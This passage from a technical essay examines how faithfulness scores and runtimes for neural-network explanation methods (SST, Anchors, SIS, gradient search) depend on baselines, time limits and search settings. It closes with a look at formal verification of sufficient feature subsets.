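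A follow-up study, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025), trained networks to predict the next step in a process such as a loan application, using four sets of records from banking and IT support. It compared explanations from self-explaining networks with those that Anchors gave for standard networks. The self-explaining networks' explanations were sufficient substantially more often and took far less time to compute. The study extends the earlier result to another kind of data but has the same limitation, because each method explained a different network.

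## How much does the faithfulness score depend on what replaces the missing features?

The same set of explanations can score 98% on one faithfulness test and 46% on another. For MNIST, Bassan and colleagues scored the subsets from each post-hoc method with three tests. The robust test attacks the pixels outside the subset, keeping each within 0.12 of its actual value. The probabilistic test fills those pixels with random values, and the baseline test sets them to zero (black).

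| Method | Size | Robust | Probabilistic | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| GS | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

SIS comes first on the robust and baseline tests but last on the probabilistic test. The network and the subsets are the same in all three columns, so these differences come from the tests alone. The robust and baseline columns can differ without contradiction because the attack never turns a white pixel black.

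The probabilistic column is harder to interpret. Its scores are 3 to 7 points lower than the scores under attack, although Bassan and colleagues write in their appendix that the random values for MNIST stay within the same narrow range as the attack. Random values in that range should change fewer predictions than the attack, because the attack also starts from random values and then searches for values that change the prediction. Noise over the full range from black to white would probably have lowered the scores much further, as it did on CIFAR-10. The test may have used a range in between, or required each subset to preserve the prediction over several random draws.

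### SIS subsets pass their own test by construction

SIS returns a subset S only if the model gives class c a probability of at least τ when S is kept and every other feature is set to its replacement value. If τ is above 0.5, no other class can be more probable than c, so the prediction stays the same. The baseline test checks whether the prediction stays the same, so if it uses SIS's own replacement values, every returned subset passes and the score has to be 100%. A poor search would return subsets that are larger than necessary, but they would still be sufficient.

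The score of 46.1% therefore suggests that the search and the test used different settings. The most likely difference is the replacement value, since the original SIS uses average pixels and the test uses black. Suppose a classifier takes two pixels and labels an image "zero" if the ring pixel is brighter than the centre pixel by at least 0.3. In the image to explain, the ring is 1 and the centre is 0. If we keep only the centre and replace the ring with an average grey of 0.5, the difference is 0.5, so {centre} is sufficient. If we replace the ring with black, both pixels are 0 and the same subset fails.

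A threshold of 0.5 or less, which the published settings don't rule out, could also explain the score. With ten classes, the model might give the original class a probability of 0.4 and another class 0.5, which would satisfy τ = 0.4 but change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues mention applying a black background "to mask the MNIST images" for both SST and the post-hoc methods. If SIS also searched with black, the replacement values matched and the threshold becomes the most likely explanation. But they add that the black background makes the digit easier to interpret, so they may only be describing how they drew the pictures.

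The text results show the same problem. With BERT's mask token as the baseline, SIS scored 97.89% on IMDB, close to the 100% expected when the settings match, but only 49.29% on SNLI. The argument for 100% holds for any number of classes, so SNLI's third class doesn't explain the gap.

An Anchors rule with a precision of 0.95 preserves the prediction for 95% of new inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution used in the search. If the test draws one such input per explanation, the average score should be about 95% or higher, minus a small allowance for rules certified on misleading samples (δ = 0.05). Even if one rule in twenty were wrongly certified and never preserved the prediction, the expected score would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The scores on MNIST (91.06%) and IMDB (89.1%) are close to this worst case, but the 35.24% on SNLI is far below it. Either the test drew its words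 from a different distribution, or many of the rules never reached the required precision. The score also depends on the number of draws, because a rule with a precision of 0.95 preserves the prediction on ten draws in a row only 60% of the time.

A method's score on a test that uses its own replacement values is useful for checking that the code and settings are right, but not for ranking methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar case, in which some methods that score every feature make the scores add up exactly to the change in the model's output, and so trivially pass any metric that checks this sum. A test with different replacement values is more informative, but it measures how well a subset transfers to conditions its search never considered.

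### Training for one test and scoring on another

SST illustrates the same point through training, because each network is trained to pass one particular test. Bassan and colleagues also scored each network on the tests it was not trained to pass.

| Dataset | Trained for | Size | Robust | Probabilistic | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| MNIST | probabilistic | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
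| MNIST | baseline | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |
| SNLI | probabilistic | 53.69% | – | 95.35% | 93.12% |
| SNLI | baseline | 39% | – | 44.81% | 95.88% |
| IMDB | probabilistic | 49.7% | – | 95.67% | 77.7% |
| IMDB | baseline | 28.96% | – | 75.7% | 98.05% |

SST leads on the MNIST baseline test only when the network was trained for that test. The networks trained for the other two tests scored 11.82% and 8.16%, below all three post-hoc methods. Bassan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the black baseline being far outside the training distribution.

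A subset of words that preserves the prediction when random words replace the rest may not do so with mask tokens, and vice versa. On SNLI, training with random words carried over well to mask tokens, but training with mask tokens did not carry over to random words. The researchers suggest that random words are the stricter test because they can push the prediction towards another class. The IMDB results fit this less well, since subsets that preserved the prediction 95.67% of the time with random words did so only 77.7% of the time with mask tokens.

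The width of the range matters as much as the type of test. The researchers trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of twelve values of ε and attacked it within the same range.

| ε | Robust faithfulness | Size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.31% | 10.2% | −0.13 |
| 0.05 | 95.09% | 0.91% | +0.7 |
| 0.12 | 90.43% | 12.99% | −1.96 |
| 0.2 | 85.34% | 25.49% | −3.32 |
| 0.3 | 78.88% | 35.9% | −9.92 |
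| 0.5 | 68.05% | 31.99% | −14.09 |

For a fixed network and fixed subsets, widening the range cannot raise the true score, because the wider range includes every input in the narrower one. Here the networks and subsets also changed, but faithfulness still fell almost steadily as the range widened. The explanation sizes followed no such trend, and much of their variation is probably due to differences between training runs. Anchors, SIS and GS have robust scores only at ε = 0.12, so their order at 0.05 and 0.2 is unknown.

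The effect is largest with random replacement. On CIFAR-10, an SST network trained with random values within 0.12 of the actual ones kept 9.4% of the image and scored 87.92%. Another, trained with random values from the full range, scored only 15.95% even though it kept 50.75% of the image. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. The second network may never have learned to choose pixels, since the share it kept is close to the 50% at which the MNIST networks settled when their selection hardly changed during training.

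### What would an empty explanation score?

Adding features to a robustly sufficient subset never makes it insufficient, so no subset can score lower than the empty set on the robust test. The empty set's score is the share of inputs for which the network's prediction survives every change of the size tested, even when no features are held fixed.

Bassan and colleagues don't report this floor, but several of their results suggest it is high. Of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, SIS fixed about 18, Anchors 70 and GS 316, yet their robust scores lie within 0.6 points of each other. The SST network trained with random values fixed about 5 pixels and still scored 98.85%. On ImageNet, an SST network trained with random values within 0.12 kept 0.07% of the image, or about 35 pixels at the usual resolution, and scored 80.05% on its own test. These scores probably depend more on the networks' resistance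 to small changes than on which pixels were chosen.

The empty set passes the baseline test only when the network predicts the same class for the input as for a completely black image. Each digit makes up roughly 9% to 11% of the MNIST test set, so the empty set should score about 10%. The two SST networks trained for other tests scored no higher than that. Anchors and GS did only slightly better, at 16% to 17%, while SIS was clearly higher, at 46.1%.

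On text, some scores are below this level. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the empty set, which keeps no words, should score about 50% on the mask-token test. The two versions of Anchors scored 39.6% and 23.37%. SNLI has three classes of nearly equal size, so the empty set should score about 33%, and the similar-word version of Anchors scored 33.94%. Both estimates assume that the length of a fully masked text doesn't reveal its class. Scores can fall below the empty set's because adding features can destroy baseline sufficiency.

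MNIST allows another control that ignores the model. Most of each image is already black, so replacing those pixels with black changes nothing. Keeping only the non-black pixels, about 19% of an average image, therefore reproduces the original and scores 100% on the baseline test. These subsets are smaller and more faithful than those from the SST network trained for that test, which kept 23.69% of the pixels and scored 96.52%. The GS subsets covered 40% of the image, enough to include the whole digit, so their score of 16.72% means that they usually left out important parts of it.

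Scoring random subsets of the same size would separate the effect of how many features are kept from the effect of which ones. As an invented example, suppose the empty set scored 75% on ImageNet and a random fifth of the superpixels scored 80%. Of the 88.94% that Anchors reached, 75 points would then be due to the network, 5 to the amount of image kept and about 9 to the choice of superpixels. Carter and colleagues used this kind of control on CIFAR-10, where random pixels did no better than chance on the original networks. Bassan and colleagues report no random subsets. The control would matter most for GS, which kept 79% of each ImageNet photograph.

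The robust scores are uncertain for another reason. The attack can miss counterexamples, so the true score can be lower than the reported one but never higher:

true score of the empty set ≤ true score of S ≤ score of S under attack

An SIS score of 98.08% means at most 98.08% of the tested subsets are robustly sufficient. The gap between reported and true scores can also differ between methods, so a stronger attack could change their ranking. Bassan and colleagues note that gradient attacks become less effective when ε is very large. This may be why faithfulness in the CIFAR-10 experiment rose from 64.95% at ε = 0.45 to 68.05% at 0.5. A lower bound above the floor requires a proof that no counterexample exists, which formal verifiers try to provide.

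### Does training on altered inputs solve the problem?

Test inputs that mix real features with replacement values are often out-of-distribution, which is why SST trains on them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argued that such inputs undermine both the explanations and their scores. Training determines how a model responds to realistic inputs, but its response to other inputs depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as its random initial weights. A reader who expects an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data may instead get one that reflects these factors.

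For example, suppose two yes/no features, a and b, are always equal in the data, and the correct answer is yes when both are 1. The rules "a and b" and "a or b" are then both always correct, so which one a network learns may depend on its starting weights. To test whether {a} is sufficient to explain a yes, the zero baseline replaces b with 0, which gives the input (1, 0), one that never occurs in the data. The test finds {a} insufficient if the network learned the first rule and sufficient if it learned the second.

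As a remedy, Hase and colleagues proposed also training the model on copies of the inputs with randomly chosen features removed, paired with their original labels.

The main objection is that this training produces a different model, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, an altered copy of (1, 1) is (1, 0), still labelled yes. A network that had learned "a and b" would have to switch to something like "a or b". Its answers on real data would stay the same, but {a} would now be sufficient. This smaller explanation is correct only for the new network, so an auditor can't use it to explain decisions the old network has already made.

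The alternative is to keep the model and choose more realistic replacements, for instance by having a generative model fill in the gaps. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness of this approach. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the test removes the snow, the generative model is likely to paint it back in, based on the rest of the picture. The snow would then wrongly appear not to matter. In the same way, a small piece of the image could pass as a sufficient subset because the generative model had restored the real evidence.

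### Different baselines, different winners

In a paper released in December 2025, Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline affects comparisons between attribution methods, which give every pixel an importance score. They used two common metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces pixels from most to least important and tracks how quickly the model's score for the class falls. Insertion starts with a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first.

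One study applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 images for Deletion. It repeated the scoring with 11 baselines, including black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The Deletion ranking changed considerably with the baseline, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a baseline that suits it. Results for a vision transformer were similarly unstable. An earlier study had proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score as a more stable measure, but this did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

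The effect appears even in linear models. Take f = 3·x₁ + x₂ and the input (0.1, 1). Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 0.3, and replacing x₂ lowers it by 1, so a good method should rank x₂ first. If the test instead lowers a feature by a random amount that averages 0.5, the output falls by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ should come first. Picard and colleagues prove the general version. With zeros, the best methods rank features by weight times value, and with noise they rank them by weight alone. (Their printed version adds positive noise, which would reverse the best order, but the value of the feature still drops out.)

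Insertion rankings were much more stable for the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't regard this as a sign of reliability. They measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the Insertion score came from images that were clearly out of distribution, while most of the Deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Early Insertion images consist of a few real pixels on an artificial background, as do the images used in baseline tests of small subsets. The rankings may be stable only because the same methods are quickest to restore an image the network recognises.

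None of the 11 baselines removed the evidence for the class without also making the image unfamiliar. Many weren't neutral either, since the network confidently assigned a class to images that contained only the baseline. Picard and colleagues propose generating a baseline for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations in the network's last hidden layer to zero. These baselines gave a better trade-off between removing evidence and keeping the image familiar, and they varied greatly between networks. A black background may therefore be close to neutral for one network and strong evidence for a class in another, which makes it even harder to compare SST networks with standard ones.

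The experiments did not include Anchors or SIS, so they don't show how the ranking of the three methods would change. But the MNIST scores show the same kind of instability with only three tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates attribution methods on 1,000 images and measures how the choice between two kinds of replacement affects the scores.

Replacement values also matter inside the methods. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, November 2026) examined newer versions of integrated gradients that use generative models to choose both the baseline and the path from it to the image. It tested these and other methods on three image datasets with two networks each, always using the average colour as the replacement in the scoring. Replacing the standard black baseline with one random noise image was alone enough to lower the average Deletion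 score from 0.264 to 0.127, where lower is better. The curved paths from generative models brought no consistent benefit over straight lines, and reported improvements had come mainly from the change of baseline.

### When the definitions of faithfulness disagree

Metrics can disagree even when they use the same replacement values, because they can measure different things. Kavak and Wachinger tested 13 configurations on both networks with five faithfulness metrics. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient came eighth on Deletion but first on a metric that checks whether more important groups of pixels change the output more. Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient came last on Deletion and sixth on Insertion. The metrics still partly agreed, since Kavak and Wachinger's own method came first on four of them and second on the other.

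*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can reverse each other's rankings. It defines sufficiency as the drop in the model's score when only the chosen features remain, so smaller is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the chosen features are removed, so larger is better. Infidelity applies to methods that score every feature, and measures how badly those scores predict the effect of changing the input.

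Their example has four yes/no features, all equal to 1, and zeros replace any missing features. The model's score for the full input is 20, and each explanation selects the two features it scores highest.

| Features selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency drop (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness drop (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
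| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first correctly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, but keeping only its top two features preserves almost none of the score. Switching a feature on never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on features that work against the prediction. However, the example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

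A graded measure can also rank explanations that all fail a yes/no test like those used for Anchors, SIS and GS. Dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities, and the three pairs of features then give the predicted class probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.3. With two classes, any probability below 0.5 changes the prediction, so all three pairs fail the baseline test, but the sufficiency drop still ranks them.

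Metrics can also fail to reflect the size of an explanation. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for the same artificial digit image, one of which marks far more of the image than necessary. Their Insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and both had a Deletion score of 0.118. A proposed score that subtracts a penalty for mask area separates them clearly, at 0.617 for the smaller mask and −0.019 for the larger, but the result depends on the weight given to the penalty.

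Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of features is ambiguous on its own. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. Anchors, SIS and the preservation game look for features that are enough, so comprehensiveness is the wrong criterion for them and would suit the deletion game better. Knowing that the features are meant to be enough still doesn't determine which values replace the missing features, or how often the prediction has to hold.

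The purpose of an explanation can sometimes settle what should replace the missing features. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a lender can find those reasons by looking for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who just passed. Either average could serve as a baseline in a sufficiency test, and a lender could justify it by the notice's purpose. Image benchmarks such as MNIST have no comparable rule for choosing whether to replace missing pixels with black, grey or noise.

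## What do the reported runtimes measure?

A runtime in seconds depends on how many times a method calls the model and on how fast the software and hardware run those calls. Only the number of calls is a property of the method. Bassan and colleagues report only seconds, but the number of calls can be estimated from the algorithms.

### Counting model calls

Plain SIS is the easiest method to count because BackSelect always takes the same number of steps. With p features, it tries p removals in the first step, p − 1 in the second, and so on:

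p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2

That is 15 calls for the five-feature toy model. FindSIS adds only about one call per restored feature. The table compares the call counts for images with the reported SIS times, assuming ImageNet photographs have the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Pixels | Calls for one subset | Reported seconds | Implied calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 307,720 | 4.34 | 71,000 |
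| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 524,800 | 195.25 | 2,700 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1.26 billion | 262.42 | 4.8 million |

In gradient-based search, the user sets the number of steps, which does not have to increase with image size. Each step takes a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the gradients. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) converts GPU times into equivalent numbers of forward passes. Two methods that use 32 and 50 forward-and-backward passes take about as long as 91 and 148 forward passes, so each pair takes nearly as long as three forward passes. At that rate, Fong and Vedaldi's default of 300 steps would take about as long as 900 forward passes.

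Anchors has no fixed count, because borderline and nearly tied rules need more samples, so its runtime can vary widely between inputs.

### What batching changes

The removals that BackSelect compares within one step don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process them together as a batch. Carter and colleagues point out that batching reduces the number of consecutive steps from order p² to order p. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1,024 batches replace 524,800 separate calls.

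Batching leaves the total computation unchanged and saves time only while the GPU has spare capacity. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the first batch would contain 50,176 altered copies. At 32-bit precision, the copies alone would fill about 30 gigabytes of memory, so the program would have to split them up. Gradient-based search benefits less from batching on a single image because each step starts from the previous step's mask, but it can still process many images at once.

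Runtime can therefore vary considerably with the implementation. Carter and colleagues needed 30 to 60 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with plain SIS on an RTX 2080 Ti GPU. Bassan and colleagues report 195 seconds on a newer A100, although both studies used a ResNet18. Smaller batches or a search for several subsets per image instead of one could explain the difference.

The time for SST supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, an SST network takes about 10^-5 seconds to predict and explain, while SIS took about 37 times as long for each call to a standard ResNet18. If SIS had run its calls at SST's speed, it would have finished in about 5 seconds. The SST figure is probably an average over a large batch, though the paper doesn't say how the researchers measured it. If so, a single explanation would take longer than 10^-5 seconds, but still far less time than a search.

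The text results are also odd because SIS took longer on SNLI (23.13 seconds) than on IMDB (14.9 seconds). Plain SIS needs about 31,000 model calls for a 250-word review, but only a few hundred for an SNLI sentence pair, which usually has 20 to 30 words in total. The call counts would be much closer if the program padded short texts to a fixed length and treated the padding as features. Otherwise, something other than model calls must account for most of the SNLI time.

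### How could SIS explain a photograph in 262 seconds?

Plain SIS cannot have produced the ImageNet result. It would need 1.26 billion calls, which would take 35 hours even at SST's speed of about 10^-4 seconds per pass, yet no SIS run on ImageNet reached the ten-minute limit. The average time rose 148-fold for Anchors and 18-fold for GS from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but only 1.3-fold for SIS, even though its number of calls should have risen 2,400-fold.

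Bassan and colleagues don't say which variant of SIS they used. One candidate is Batched Gradient SIS, which removes 100 pixels at a time and would need only 502 gradient evaluations. Carter and colleagues used it to find one subset for each of 32 larger photographs in one to two minutes, so 262 seconds for a single photograph would be slow.

The reported explanation size is consistent with this candidate. Dividing 50,176 pixels into blocks of 100 leaves a last block of 76, which the method restores first. The smallest non-empty subset therefore has 76 pixels, or 0.15% of the image, which is the average that Bassan and colleagues report. If the match is not a coincidence, the last block was enough for nearly every photograph, and the average depends more on the block size than on the network. That would require a low confidence threshold. The average could also be 0.15% if some subsets were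 empty and others were larger.

The other candidate is plain SIS with coarser features. Bassan and colleagues mention that SIS and Anchors may substantially reduce the input size to make the search feasible. With a grid of 32 × 32 patches, SIS would need 524,800 calls, or 2,000 per second, close to the rate on CIFAR-10. The average subset would then be about one and a half patches. It's unclear from the paper's numbers which candidate is right, but either way the SIS rows for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from different searches.

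The GS times are also hard to interpret. If GS took 300 steps, its 266.5 seconds on ImageNet would mean 0.9 seconds per step. The figures from Carter and colleagues imply roughly 0.1 seconds for a gradient step on 32 photographs, with at most ten older GPUs. GS probably took many more than 300 steps or ran inefficiently, so the near tie between SIS and GS on ImageNet is weak evidence that the two methods need similar amounts of computation.

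### Runs that reached the time limit

On IMDB, 20.05% of Anchors runs reached the ten-minute limit. If each had counted as 600 seconds, the average would be at least 120 seconds. The reported average is 22.42 seconds, so it must exclude these runs. The next table counts every unfinished run as 600 seconds, assuming that the other averages exclude them too.

| Task | Method | Unfinished runs | Reported average | Average with unfinished runs at 600 s |
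|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 20.05% | 22.42 s | 138 s |
| IMDB | Anchors, similar words | 12.26% | 19.65 s | 91 s |
| IMDB | SIS | 0% | 14.9 s | 14.9 s |
| SNLI | Anchors | 3.6% | 94.78 s | 113 s |
| SNLI | Anchors, similar words | 9.76% | 160.92 s | 204 s |
| SNLI | SIS | 0% | 23.13 s | 23.13 s |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 1.09% | 118.6 s | 124 s |

On IMDB, the correction raises Anchors' average runtime from 1.5 times that of SIS to more than nine times. The corrected averages are still lower bounds, because nobody knows how long the unfinished runs would have taken. On ImageNet the correction is small, and Anchors remains the fastest post-hoc method.

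Leaving out unfinished runs may also bias the size and faithfulness scores, since neither can be measured when a search returns no subset. Anchors adds one condition per round, so predictions that need long rules take more rounds and are more likely to run out of time. The rules it does return would then be shorter than average. But long reviews also slow the search by adding candidates, and a rule with a given number of words is a smaller percentage of a long review, so losing those runs would raise the average percentage size. The bias in percentage size could therefore be in either direction.

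The reported IMDB scores for Anchors may cover only finished runs. In that case, even if every unfinished run had returned the whole review, the average Anchors subset would have grown from 1.12% to 21% of the text, still below the 22.57% for SIS. The ranking by size would therefore stay the same, but the ranking by probabilistic faithfulness could change. Anchors scored 89.1% and SIS 88.97%, but the Anchors score over all reviews could be anywhere between 71% and 91%, depending on how many of the missing subsets would have passed.

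A faster machine finishes some of the searches that a slower one abandons, so running the same code on a better GPU could change the average size and faithfulness of the explanations as well as the runtime.

Some searches return a larger explanation when a check times out, rather than none. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search that uses a verifier to check whether a set of features is sufficient. If a check times out, the search fixes additional features, just as it does when the verifier finds a counterexample. A short time limit therefore raises the average explanation size, whereas dropping unfinished runs lowers it if the hard inputs need large subsets.

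### When does SST's extra training pay off?

The runtimes for SST leave out training, which took longer than for a standard network. Since an SST explanation takes almost no time, the number of explanations needed to recover the extra training is approximately

N = (SST training time − standard training time) / time per post-hoc explanation

On ImageNet, training took 287,057 seconds for the robust version of SST and 74,142 seconds for the standard network, a difference of about two and a half days. The table gives the formula's result for each image dataset, using the reported times per explanation.

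| Dataset | Extra training | Anchors explanations | SIS explanations | GS explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,486 s | 13,500 | 340 | 1,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,682 s | 3,400 | 14 | 180 |
| ImageNet | 212,915 s | 1,800 | 810 | 800 |

A service that explains thousands of predictions a day would recover the time quickly on any of these datasets, but a researcher who wants to inspect 100 photographs would not. The break-even point is only as reliable as the post-hoc times. If SIS on CIFAR-10 took 45 seconds per image, the middle of Carter and colleagues' range, the break-even point would be about 60 explanations instead of 14.

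For the text networks, the treatment of time-outs can matter a lot. The extra training for the baseline version of SST on IMDB took 4,739 seconds, about as long as 320 SIS explanations. The same time would cover 211 Anchors explanations at the reported average, but only 34 if unfinished runs count as 600 seconds.

Training times also depend on how many epochs, or passes through the training data, a network needs. Robust SST on ImageNet took about four times as long to train as the standard network, but it ran for 22 epochs instead of 43, so each epoch took 7.6 times as long. Most of the extra time per epoch is due to the adversarial attack on every batch. On MNIST, the baseline version of SST trained in 27 seconds, compared with 311 for the standard network. It used a learning rate ten times higher and stopped after 2 epochs instead of 43. By the formula, it saves time even before the first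 explanation, but a standard network might also train faster at that learning rate.

The calculation so far assumes that the right settings are already known. For images, Bassan and colleagues tried six learning rates for standard networks. For SST, they tried each of those rates with seven values of ξ, the weight on subset size, which makes 42 training runs instead of 6. If every ImageNet run took as long as the final one, the difference would grow to 134 days on the same hardware, enough time for about 98,000 Anchors explanations or 44,000 from SIS or GS. The researchers may have stopped poor runs early, so this is a rough upper figure.

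For someone who already has a trained model, all of the SST training time is additional. On ImageNet, this raises the break-even point to about 2,400 explanations when compared with Anchors, or 1,100 when compared with SIS or GS.

Another option is to keep the existing model and train a separate explainer for it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer to rank the pixels of an image by importance for a fixed vision transformer. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. Counting training time, the explainer became faster overall than the slowest of three existing methods after 1,190 images, and faster than the fastest after 19,190. Halving the number of altered images per training step reduced these thresholds to 530 and 8,530 images, with a small loss of quality. The output is a ranking, so a user who wants a sufficient subset would still have to choose a cut-off and test the result.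 *GRAIL* (2026) uses the same approach for heartbeat recordings and other time series. Its explainer needs only a single pass, which is about a thousand times faster than the 17.9-second calculation it replaces for each heartbeat, though the explanations are less faithful on some artificial data with weak signals.

### Reusing earlier rules in MAnchors

Anchors can also be made faster without training another network. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, store unfinished rules from earlier inputs and use them as starting points for new ones. The stored rules have a precision of about 0.8, below the final threshold of 0.95, so they are general enough to fit other inputs. For a new input, the method works as follows:

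1. It looks for the most similar earlier input. If none is similar enough, it runs Anchors from the beginning and stores an intermediate rule.
2. If it finds one, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, a rule about "best" in one review might become a rule about "nice" in another.
3. It adds conditions, using the usual sampling, until the rule reaches the required precision.

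Yu and colleagues tested the method on income data, film reviews and photographs.

| Data | Model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income | Neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income | Boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |
| Reviews | Random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× | 32% |
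| Reviews | Llama 2 (7B) | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Photographs | YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× | 47% |

The speed-ups closely match the reduction in samples. If sampling takes all the time, cutting samples by 87% should make a search about 7.7 times as fast, and the measured speed-up for Llama is 8.74 times. Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller speed-ups elsewhere partly to faster models, for which sampling takes up less of the runtime. But the method also cut samples by much less for those models. On the same reviews, it cut them by 87% for Llama and only 32% for the random forest, so other slow models may not get as large a speed-up.

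The rules for Llama became 24% longer, from an average of 4.34 conditions to 5.39, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the greatest speed-up while keeping the average change below 25% in length and 10% in coverage, so the increase in length was close to the limit. A stricter similarity requirement would reduce this increase, but the method could then reuse fewer rules.

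The toy model (a and b) or (c and d and e) shows one way that reuse can lengthen rules. If the stored rule becomes {c} for the new input, every rule the method can reach contains c, because the method only adds conditions. It might return {c, d, e} or {a, b, c}, but it can't return {a, b}, the shortest anchor.

The speed-ups don't help someone who needs a single explanation, because the memory starts empty and Yu and colleagues report that it takes up to 100 inputs per category to fill. They also set δ to 0.6, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. By the definition in *MAnchors*, a δ of 0.6 means the true precision has to reach 0.95 with a probability of only 0.4, which takes about a sixth as many samples under the simple bound for a single rule. Both methods in the table used this setting, so the comparison between them is fair, but anchors with the original guarantee would take longer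 than the reported times.

### Other ways to save model calls

Adaptive sampling, which Anchors uses, doesn't always save model calls. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) compares LUCB, a close relative of KL-LUCB, with a fixed number of samples per candidate in a search for the causes of an outcome. With a budget of 200 samples per candidate, LUCB needed 38% fewer model calls to get the same results. With a budget of 50, it saved almost no calls. The benefit of KL-LUCB in Anchors should also depend on how many samples a simpler method would have drawn.

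Searches that use a verifier can also be made faster. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reuses information from earlier checks, which is possible because all checks for one input concern the same network and differ only in which features they fix. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a much smaller network, built so that any subset of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. Checks on the small network are faster, but its minimal subsets may contain features that the original doesn't need. The method gradually makes the small network more detailed, and the explanation shrinks until it is minimal for the original network. Stopping early gives a larger explanation that is still provably sufficient, whereas an unfinished Anchors search may not yet have found any rule that meets its precision requirement.

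## How many of these subsets pass a formal check?

When researchers checked explanations from Anchors and SIS with a verifier, at most a quarter passed. In the direct comparison, 77% to 98% survived the attack, but an attack can miss counterexamples, whereas a verifier can prove that none exist.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier receives a network, an input x, a subset S and a range. It searches that range for an input that agrees with x on S but that the network classifies differently. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

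The proofs usually rely on bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* gives an example with three features, each between 0 and 1, and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. To check whether the second and third features are sufficient, the verifier keeps both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. It calculates the range of each neuron in the first layer, then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer. Class 1 scores at most 22 and class 2 at least 46, so the prediction can't change.

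Bounds calculated this way can be too wide. Suppose two neurons output the same feature, which lies between 0 and 1, and the final score is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.5. The true score is always 0.5, but if the verifier bounds the two neurons separately, it gets a lower bound of −0.5 and the check is inconclusive.

Better verifiers track how neurons depend on the same features, and they can also split the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the verifier can treat these two cases separately and get tighter bounds for each. Each split can double the number of cases, so the runtime can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

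### From single checks to a minimal explanation

The drop-one-at-a-time procedure described earlier uses these checks to build an explanation, dropping each feature that the verifier proves unnecessary. The explanation is provably subset-minimal if every check ends in a proof or a counterexample. If some checks time out, it is still provably sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

For an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, the 784 checks took 208 seconds per image. Starting with a smaller network, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* proposes, reduced this to 122 seconds. When each pixel could vary by 0.01, explanations averaged 153 pixels if the search first tried to drop the pixels the network was least sensitive to, and 231 if it went through the pixels in order.

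The range affects explanation size even more. The average explanation had 59 pixels at a range of 0.007 and 219 at 0.012. If no change within the range can alter the prediction, the minimal explanation is empty, however clearly the image shows the digit. The size of a verified explanation therefore depends partly on how easily small changes can alter the prediction.

### Why the smallest subset is so hard to find

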